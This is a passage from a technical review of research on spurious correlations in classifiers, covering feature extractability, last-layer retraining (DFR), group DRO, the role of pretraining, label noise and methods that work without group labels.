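Real training sets usually contain some counterexamples by accident. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 examples, the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not entail it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretrained models owe their robustness to these few examples.

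Tu and colleagues used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that all have high word overlap, to test models trained on MNLI. A BERT network trained from random weights scored 49.9%, no better than guessing. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the largest RoBERTa scored 77.1%. They then removed the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap from the training set. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing too, while removing the same number of random examples did no harm. Pretraining helped these models learn from scarce counterexamples, but they still needed some in the training set.

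The counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed most of the improvement on HANS.

The gains were much smaller on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data contained 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings, yet pretrained models still did badly on PAWS, a test set of such pairs. Tu and colleagues suspected that these pairs need more training examples, so they trained models directly on HANS and PAWS examples. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 training examples. This fits the extractability account well, since the code length is essentially the sum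 of the losses along a learning curve.

### Extractable but not used

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed models after fine-tuning and found that debiasing made bias easier to extract, which looks like the opposite result. Debiasing methods first train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, then train the main model to concentrate on the examples the weak model gets wrong. One method multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the probability the weak model gives the correct label. A larger γ discounts the easy examples more heavily.

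Mendelson and Belinkov froze each network and trained a linear probe to detect whether every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. They report compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model divided by the number needed with the probe, so higher values mean the overlap is easier to extract. On MNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. One of the most successful debiased models had a compression of 4.9, even though it scored 74.0% on the HANS pairs where overlap is misleading, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Increasing γ made the overlap even easier to extract.

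In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, models' robustness to the bias correlated positively with how extractable the bias was, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models, so the individual figures mean little, but on MNLI every debiasing method made word overlap both more extractable and less harmful.

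This is consistent with the results of Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before the network had learned the task. Extractability at that stage indicates which features the network will learn first. After training, the last layer may not use a feature that a new probe can easily extract, or may use it to correct for the shortcut. For example, a model that has learned when overlap is misleading plausibly needs to detect overlap well.

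Showing that a trained model uses a feature requires an intervention. *UNMASK* (2026) reports such causal tests on classifiers fine-tuned on MNLI. Word overlap had the largest effects, at 11 to 15 percentage points. Three features associated with contradiction affected BERT but not the other architecture, although both were fine-tuned on the same data.

### Tests on newer models

The most thorough recent test is by Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that language models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on some of the relabeled examples without explaining the rule. Every model learned these examples perfectly. They then tested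 whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also answer "crab" for Munich.

A linear probe's performance on the original relation before fine-tuning closely predicted this, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations within each model. The correlations remained at 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers and training examples, how often the names appear in pretraining text, and the model's accuracy on the original facts. The models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, Mehri and Schütze probed frozen activations, first reducing them to the 16 directions with the most variance. A relation that was linearly available but accounted for little of the variance would have scored badly, so their measure partly reflects prominence. However, they didn't test a core feature against a spurious one, and the alternative to using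 the relation was memorizing the examples.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes a feature to be used. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) comes closer to testing causation by changing the representation. It compares copies of Pythia, an open language model, that differ only in the random seed used for pretraining. After the same fine-tuning on facts about invented people, cities and countries, the copies with 410 million parameters scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on questions that required combining two facts. Training a weaker copy to match a better one's representation near the top of the network raised its score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Matching representations at a middle layer added little beyond the effect of regularization. These results show that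 the representation matters for generalization, but they don't isolate the extractability of any one feature.

An easily extracted feature can also be the one worth using. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) studies detectors of AI-written text, where the simple feature is roughly how typical the text is under the language model. It reports that a probe on a frozen model, fitted to about 25 examples per class, scored 0.893 on text from generators absent from its training data, while a detector fully fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples scored 0.831. With the same data, full fine-tuning still did better than the probe on four of five architectures, but what it added to the simple feature did not carry over to new generators.

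## Removing spurious reliance by retraining only the last layer

A trained network can make little use of a feature that a new probe could easily recover from its representation. If that feature is the core one, retraining the last layer should be enough to repair the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues based Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) on this idea. Because DFR leaves the representation unchanged, it also shows how much of a network's reliance on a spurious feature comes from the last layer alone.

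### The procedure

DFR needs a held-out set, separate from the training data, in which every example has a group label such as "waterbird on land". It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, imbalanced training set.
2. Discard the head. Run the held-out examples through the frozen extractor, and rescale each coordinate of the representation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
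3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new linear head to this balanced subset by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes with labels y = ±1, step 4 chooses the weights w and offset b that minimize

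Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|,

where zᵢ is the representation of example i. The first sum is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

In the earlier worked example, the background's weight grew at first because background and label agreed on 95% of the images. In a group-balanced subset, they agree on exactly half, so the weight stays at zero however prominent the background is.

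The penalty matters because balanced data are scarce. The Waterbirds held-out set contains only 133 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset has 532 images, while a ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 coordinates. With more coordinates than images, a linear head can usually fit the labels perfectly in many ways, some of which use the background. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. The only setting to tune is the penalty's strength λ, which Kirichenko and colleagues chose by fitting heads on half of the held-out data and comparing their worst-group accuracy on the other half. On CelebA, a single fit scored 85%, and averaging three fits raised this to 88.6%.

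Fitting the new head to held-out images gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, but fitting it to a balanced subset of the training images gave only 90.2% and 80.7%. The extractor has already fitted the few minority examples in the training set, so it represents them differently from new ones. Retraining the last block of layers along with the head also reduced worst-group accuracy, to 90.7% and 83.0%.

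### Evidence that the core feature was already there

To find out what a network learns when the background is a misleading cue, Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

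| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background matched the bird in 100% of training images, the two predicted the label equally well. The network did badly on ordinary images, but with the background removed it did almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Its output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that it failed on mismatched images because the background's contribution favoured the wrong class and was often larger than the bird's.

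The researchers also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. The results were nearly the same. At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images with no bird. This counts against the usual explanation that the background is easier to learn. The two seem to be about equally easy for an ImageNet-pretrained network, which fits Lim and colleagues' finding that a pretrained ResNet-18 followed the bird and the background about equally.

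ImageNet pretraining also complicates the main result, because the bird features may have come from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds. An ImageNet network that was never fine-tuned on Waterbirds does nearly as well once it has a new last layer.

The Dominoes experiments avoid this problem because those networks started from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a new head on balanced data. When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new head classified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on bottom halves alone. When the digit matched the label in every training image, new heads still classified the bottom half well if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but failed if it showed a car or a truck.

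A control experiment makes the results at 100% correlation look weaker. The researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, without ever showing them a bottom half, and then fitted new heads on complete images. These heads scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles (chance is 50%). The networks trained on complete images at 100% correlation clearly beat the control only on digits, with about 99%. On clothing they did no better, so they may not have learned anything about clothes, since features learned for telling a zero from a one are apparently good enough to tell a coat from a dress.

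So the conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks can suppress a harder feature is smaller than it first appears. With a perfect correlation and a large gap in difficulty, a network trained from scratch may barely learn the core feature, and then no new head can recover it. When 1% of the training examples were counterexamples, a new head could recover the core feature, even for cars and trucks.

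A network that can read the core feature can also still rely on the spurious one. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured the influence of each feature on Dominoes images, which pair a vehicle (the core feature) with a digit (the spurious one). They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another, recorded how much the network's output changed, and calculated the vehicle half's share of the total change. This share was 69.9% after ERM and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on images whose digits carried no information about the label.

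Chew and Wang attribute the remaining influence to average pooling. Just before the representation, a convolutional network holds a grid of activations for each feature, with one value per image region. Individual grid positions responded almost entirely to either the digit or the vehicle, but pooling mixes the two by averaging each grid into a single number. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of positions and retrained it together with the head on balanced data, the vehicle's share rose to 95.2%.

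### Group DRO and the benchmark results

The standard method for comparison is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and multiplies the gradient step by the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore have more influence on the network.

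This does little for a network large enough to fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and the two objectives have the same solutions. With ordinary settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, by ending training early or using a much stronger penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, raising this penalty to 10,000 times its usual strength increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% but lowered ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%. The worked example suggests a reason for ERM's drop, since a strong weight penalty can keep a learner relying on the most prominent feature permanently.

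The smallest groups still had the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This put more weight on small groups during training and raised the Waterbirds result to 90.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with ERM and with the best group DRO results on four datasets. They used BERT for the two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI (the full name of MNLI), the spurious feature here is negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as women, Muslims or Black people. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy.

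| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

DFR lowered mean accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Some loss is unavoidable because the mean weights each group by its share of the training data. On Waterbirds, for example, a classifier that ignores the background loses a cue that predicts the correct label 95% of the time.

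Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set. However, DFR fits the head to the held-out examples, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. This gives DFR an advantage on Waterbirds, where the held-out set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has 56.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a version of DFR that uses the same data as group DRO. They removed the minority groups from the training set, trained the extractor on the rest, and used the removed examples to help fit the head. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 66.5% on CivilComments. This version matches group DRO on CelebA and trails it by 1.5 to 4.7 points on the other three datasets. I find it more impressive than the main results, because the extractors were trained without any minority examples. With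 its original head, the CivilComments network scored 8.4% on the worst group.

Later work suggests that the gain comes from the balanced data rather than from training in two stages. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training set and the held-out set, with the amount of data fixed. Retraining the head clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. A head retrained at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

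Hill and colleagues had instead expected retraining to work by moving the head towards the maximum-margin solution. But the head had not reached that solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and margins didn't predict group accuracy well. Their results also account for variants of DFR that need fewer group labels, because these variants balance the groups indirectly.

The main requirement is therefore a balanced held-out set, which may be hard to get. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested DFR and group DRO with little data and a held-out set as biased as the training set. Methods that use explanations of the network's predictions generally did better than either. The most consistent of these adds altered copies of the training images to break the correlation. Delzer and Bender also found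 that the held-out sets contained too few minority examples to choose a method's settings reliably.

### What group DRO changes in the network

Group DRO trains every layer, so its advantage over ERM could come from a better representation, a better head or both. To separate these possibilities, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with each method and then gave them all new heads with DFR. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO with early stopping scored 90.6%. With new heads, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO scored 90%. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four other datasets.

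| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, new head | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |

(This version of CivilComments treats all the identity mentions as one attribute, so its numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones. FMOW consists of satellite images from different world regions. Its held-out and test images are more recent than its training images, so a new head also adapts the network to the newer images, which explains why it helped both methods.)

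Most of group DRO's advantage disappears once both networks have new heads. DFR could not improve the best group DRO networks on any dataset except FMOW, so their heads were already close to optimal. Group DRO seems to do mainly what DFR does, but it takes much more computation because it trains the whole network, usually several times to find good settings.

The same comparison shows why group DRO depends on early stopping. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 66.3% without early stopping, and a new head brought it back to 90.4%. The extra training had made the head worse, but the core feature could still be decoded from the representation. Weight decay also mainly affects the head. ERM networks trained on CelebA without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of any setting, about 5 points below the best, but had the highest after DFR.

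DFR measures whether the core feature is linearly available, but it can miss differences in how prominent that feature is, because balanced data remove most of the advantage that a prominent spurious feature would otherwise have. Group DRO might still make the bird more prominent than ERM does, which could matter to someone who later fits a head on *unbalanced* data. Izmailov and colleagues didn't test this.

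### Backgrounds and shapes in ImageNet classifiers

Each benchmark has a known spurious feature and a few groups. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on ImageNet classifiers, which rely on backgrounds and textures even though nobody designed them to.

The background experiments used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, and a version with each object pasted onto a random background. They kept an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 frozen and fitted one head on the original photographs and another on the pasted ones. The first head scored 92% on objects against black, so the representation clearly contained information about the objects, but it scored 86% on objects against random backgrounds. The second head did better than the first on random backgrounds and lost little accuracy on the originals.

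The change was smaller than on Waterbirds. On images with random backgrounds, the first head predicted the background's class instead of the object's 14.8% of the time, and the second head did so 11.2% of the time. Changing the background left the prediction the same in 87.5% of cases with the first head and 92.4% with the second.

The second test concerns shape bias, which is how often a classifier goes by shape when an image's shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. To encourage the use of shape, researchers train on Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer has replaced the original textures. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads on stylized images, ordinary images or both, and compared them with networks that other researchers had trained in full on the same data.

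| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same network, new head fitted on stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Same network, new head fitted on both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| All layers trained on stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| All layers trained on both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

When trained on both kinds of image, a new head raised shape bias about two thirds as much as full training did, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, and took only minutes to train on one GPU. When trained on stylized images alone, it raised shape bias about a fifth as much as full training did. Texture still helps on half of the mixed data, so a fully trained network can keep using it there, and its shape bias stays low too. Stylized images alone force a network to learn shape, and full training can build new features for this while a new head can't. The ImageNet-trained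 representation contains some information about shape, but probably much less than a network needs to rely on shape as heavily as the one trained only on stylized images does.

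## Where the core features come from, and when retraining the last layer is not enough

DFR can show that a fine-tuned network contains the core feature, but not whether the feature came from pretraining or from training on the target data. To tell which, Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new head to each pretrained network twice, once before ordinary fine-tuning on the target data and once after.

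### What pretraining supplies and what target training adds

The table gives worst-group accuracy with a new head in both cases. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network than ResNet, ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and DeBERTa is a successor to BERT.

| Dataset | Network | Pretrained only | After target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 88.2% | 92.9% |
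| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | 94% | 94.3% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 that had never seen the training images came within about 3 points of group DRO. Training the ConvNeXt on the target data added almost nothing. This isn't very surprising, because many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Researchers still use it with newer networks. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), for example, tests CLIP and DINOv2 on it and other datasets, and describes these benchmarks as relatively close to the pretraining distribution.

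On CelebA, target training improved every network. The best score was 88.3% without target training and 92.2% with it, but these scores came from ConvNeXts of different sizes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training on either one. In many of the networks, gender became harder to decode from the representation during training, even though it helps predict the label.

Satellite images and chest X-rays look much less like ImageNet photographs, and target training improved every network on these too. The best satellite network still reached only 50.6% on its worst region. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut is a chest drain, which treats it. The data contain no healthy patients with drains, so a group-balanced set is impossible. Izmailov and colleagues instead fitted the new head to all the held-out images, which raised the worst-group AUC (the chance of ranking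 a random sick patient above a random healthy one) only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

MultiNLI has three labels, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and BERT's representation without fine-tuning did barely better. Yet pretraining was essential, because a BERT network trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4% with a new head, compared with 73.8% for one that started from pretrained weights. Pretraining had made the core feature much easier to learn without making it linearly available. This is closer to the extractability that Lovering and colleagues measured by fine-tuning whole networks, and a probe on the frozen representation would have detected little of it. A new head detected negation words, the spurious feature, more accurately on the network trained from random weights (94.9% worst-group accuracy) than on the pretrained one (83.6%).

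On every dataset where Izmailov and colleagues tracked target training, five passes through the data were enough for near-optimal accuracy with a new last layer. Target training can also favour the wrong feature. Erasing random blocks of the training images, a common way of adding variety, lowered accuracy on Waterbirds, probably because a block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background.

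### Random, supervised and self-supervised starting weights

To compare kinds of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each image dataset from five starting points: random weights, weights from supervised training on ImageNet, and weights from each of three self-supervised methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). The self-supervised methods do not use the ImageNet labels and instead train the network to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations.

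With new heads, supervised pretraining did best overall and the self-supervised methods were close behind, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on ImageNet's labels. Random weights did badly on Waterbirds and the satellite images. They were also worse than pretrained weights on CelebA, but by much less. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, which may explain part of why the gap is smaller, although the satellite dataset is also large, at about 77,000 images.

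The choice of pretraining text mattered little on MultiNLI. BERT pretrained on multilingual Wikipedia scored 72%, less than 2 points below the English version.

### When target training damages the features

Target training helped or did little in these comparisons, but it can also make a pretrained representation worse. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that the outcome depends on whether the core or the spurious feature is noisier. Noise here means randomness in the relationship between a feature and the label that no model can remove. For example, wrong labels could make the core feature noisy, and birds on the "wrong" background could make the spurious feature noisy.

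In a simplified version of their model, the label is y = c + ε₁, where c is the core feature. In the training data the spurious feature is s = y + ε₂, but in the new environment it is only ε₂. Let η₁² and η₂² be the variances of the two noises. The best prediction on the training data is

α·c + (1 − α)·s, with α = η₂² / (η₁² + η₂²).

This is the usual rule for combining two noisy measurements, which gives more weight to the less noisy one. Even a perfect learner therefore uses both features.

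If the network stores only this weighted sum, in a single coordinate, a new head can rescale the coordinate but can't separate its two parts. If the core feature has variance 1, the core noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the spurious noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, then α is 0.9, and the best new head has a squared error about 11% above the minimum. If we swap the two noise levels, α is 0.1. To recover c in full, the head would have to multiply the coordinate by 10, which would also amplify the spurious part, now pure noise. The best compromise has a squared error about six times the minimum.

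Ye and colleagues prove similar bounds for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. When the core noise is smaller, the error after retraining approaches a value at most (1 + η₁²/η₂²) times the minimum. When the core noise is larger, the error can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with η₁²/η₂².

They tested this on ImageNet-pretrained ResNets by flipping labels, except in the final test set, and comparing new heads fitted before and after target training. On Dominoes, the effect of target training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12 as the vehicle labels became noisier relative to the digits. On Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the images, target training gained 1.8 points with clean labels. It was already harmful when 6% of the labels were wrong, and at 10% it lowered the result by 5.5 points. On CelebA, the gain shrank from 2.5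 points to 0.5 but didn't become a loss. The usual benchmarks have nearly clean labels, so they are a favourable case for DFR.

To protect part of the pretrained representation, the paper's algorithm finds the representation's highest-variance directions without using labels and freezes them. It then trains a second copy of the network to supply the remaining coordinates. With a quarter of the coordinates frozen, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.4% at 10% label noise, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training. With clean labels, it was 94.5%, compared with 95.0%.

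Freezing *all* the coordinates did just as well at 10% noise (93.1%), which again reflects how much of Waterbirds ImageNet already covers. The method also relies on the core feature being prominent after pretraining, because the frozen part keeps only high-variance directions. If the core feature is faint, as in the background-heavy example, freezing could keep the background features and discard the bird features.

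### Separate and mixed neurons

A new head fails in the one-coordinate example because both features share that coordinate. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu and colleagues found that networks often represent the core and spurious features in different units. They trained a small network on strings of binary inputs, where the core feature was the parity of ten inputs and the spurious feature was the parity of four others. The two parities matched in 90% of the examples. Some hidden units learned the spurious feature early and kept it, while others slowly learned the core feature. In image networks, they fitted one head to each feature and found that very few units had large weights in both heads.

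This explains how DFR can work without changing the representation, because the new head only has to give less weight to the spurious units. Ordinary training doesn't remove those units. When the correlation was strong, the spurious feature remained easy to decode long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularization. It faded only when the correlation was weak, at around 60% agreement.

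The spurious feature also slows learning of the core feature. Suppose the two features agree on a share λ of the examples, and part of the network already predicts as well as possible from the spurious feature. Most examples then have a low loss and produce small gradients. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would be without the correlation. At λ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, this is 19%. With unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core feature perfectly at λ = 0.99, but a limited dataset may have too few useful examples for this.

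Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their two features are completely separate by construction, which may not be true of real data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied the classification of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. For retraining and testing, they created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images.

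| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improves from 64.4% to 85.8%, because they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM. But after DFR the lowest group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so the gain in worst-group accuracy as usually defined is 13 points instead of 21. Both kinds of lesion are easier to classify when there is a patch. This may be because the network can distinguish real patches from pasted ones, in which case the patch would still reveal the label.

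Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded only to patches and others only to lesions, as *Complexity Matters* would predict. But some of the neurons that DFR kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. Changing the weight on such a neuron cannot remove its response to the patch while keeping its response to the lesion. This evidence comes from a few selected images, and Le and colleagues warn that activation maps may be inaccurate, but it fits Chew and Wang's finding that average pooling mixes features that were separate earlier in the network.

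### Using earlier layers

If the final representation has mixed or lost a feature, an earlier layer may still contain it in usable form. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, froze trained networks, fitted a linear classifier to each layer, and chose the best layer using validation data from the shifted distribution. When they also fitted the classifiers to shifted data, as DFR does, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last one by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious attributes.

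For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the differences were small, from −0.2 to +1.3 points on coloured digits and corrupted photographs. The weakness of the last layer may therefore be mostly limited to certain architectures. Classifiers with nonlinear layers gave similar results, so the last layer of the ResNets seems to have lost some of the information instead of storing it in a form that a linear head can't use.

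Earlier layers also helped when the classifiers were trained only on the ordinary, biased data. On CelebA, the gain over the last layer was about 20 points. Choosing the layer still requires validation data from the shifted distribution, though far less than fitting a classifier does.

### Doing without group labels

The need for group labels is a more practical objection to DFR. An engineer often doesn't know what the spurious feature is, and labelling it can be expensive even when it is known. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own mistakes to find the minority examples. (The first author is a different Qiu from that of *Complexity Matters*.)

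Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains the network on 80% of the training set and refits the head on the other 20%. Each example in this second part has a weight proportional to

β_y · exp(−γ·p),

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the size of the example's class, and γ controls how strongly mistakes count. At γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 42 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, this setting gave the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight each, although their shares of the images range from 1% to 73%. A penalty keeps the new head close to the old one so that it doesn't concentrate entirely on the hard examples.

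LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried two other approaches. One balances the held-out data by class and ignores groups. The other, SELF, compares the network with a copy saved early in training and fine-tunes the head on examples where the two disagree. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels for fitting the head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
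|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR (Kirichenko and colleagues) | yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| DFR (rerun by LaBonte and colleagues) | yes | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% |
| AFR | no | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| Class-balanced head | no | 92.6% | 73.7% | 64.7% |
| SELF | no | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |

The class-balanced result on Waterbirds is less impressive than it looks because each type of bird in the held-out set appears equally often on land and on water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where balancing the classes leaves the groups unbalanced, the method falls 13 points short of DFR.

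LaBonte and colleagues also described a "free lunch". They held back part of the training set and refitted the head on it with balanced classes. This beat class-balanced training on the whole set by up to 17 points, even though the held-back part had the same group imbalance as the rest. Hill and colleagues trace much of the gain to a weak baseline. The whole-network training had balanced the classes by showing examples from rarer classes more often, which harms worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Without class balancing in either stage, the gain disappeared.

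AFR and SELF still use some group labels to choose their settings. AFR needs very few. On Waterbirds, five labelled examples were almost enough, whereas DFR fitted to the same five did worse than ERM. AFR has a more fundamental problem on CelebA. The classifier does poorly on blond women as well as blond men, and because there are about 14 times as many blond women, they get most of the extra weight. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues trained a separate neural network to find the best possible weights from the predictions and class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. With group-balanced weights, the same classifier reached 86%.

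Using mistakes to identify minority examples also assumes that most mistakes have the same cause, but mislabelled images produce mistakes too. Just Train Twice trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with 10% label noise, it scored 78.6% on Waterbirds, 9 points below ERM. Relying on mistakes also requires the spurious feature to be much easier to learn than the core one. *Complexity Matters* reports that when the two were closer in difficulty, two methods based on an early-stopped network identified the minority group poorly and didn't improve worst-group accuracy. Neither experiment included AFR or SELF, but AFR also gives extra weight to mistakes, and SELF also depends on an early-stopped network.

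### Whitening and newer networks

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose a method that needs no group labels and doesn't try to find minority examples. Whitening divides each principal direction of the representation by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. They show why this matters for the maximum-margin classifier. Written in whitened coordinates, the quantity it minimizes is

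Σ vₖ²/λₖ,

where vₖ is the weight on direction k and λₖ is that direction's original variance. Dividing by λₖ produces the preference for prominent features described earlier, and whitening removes it by making every λₖ equal to 1. (DFR's rescaling of individual coordinates doesn't do this, because the coordinates remain correlated.)

In the earlier background-heavy example, the head needed 337 gradient steps to classify mismatched images correctly. After whitening it needs one, because a single step of size 1 reaches the least-squares solution, f = c. But whitening doesn't change which solution is best, so when the example includes noise, the best head still follows the background, as it did before whitening. Whitening can also amplify directions that contain mostly noise, particularly when there are about as many coordinates as examples. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the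 estimated variances. They report gains on standard benchmarks, including when they combined whitening with DFR.

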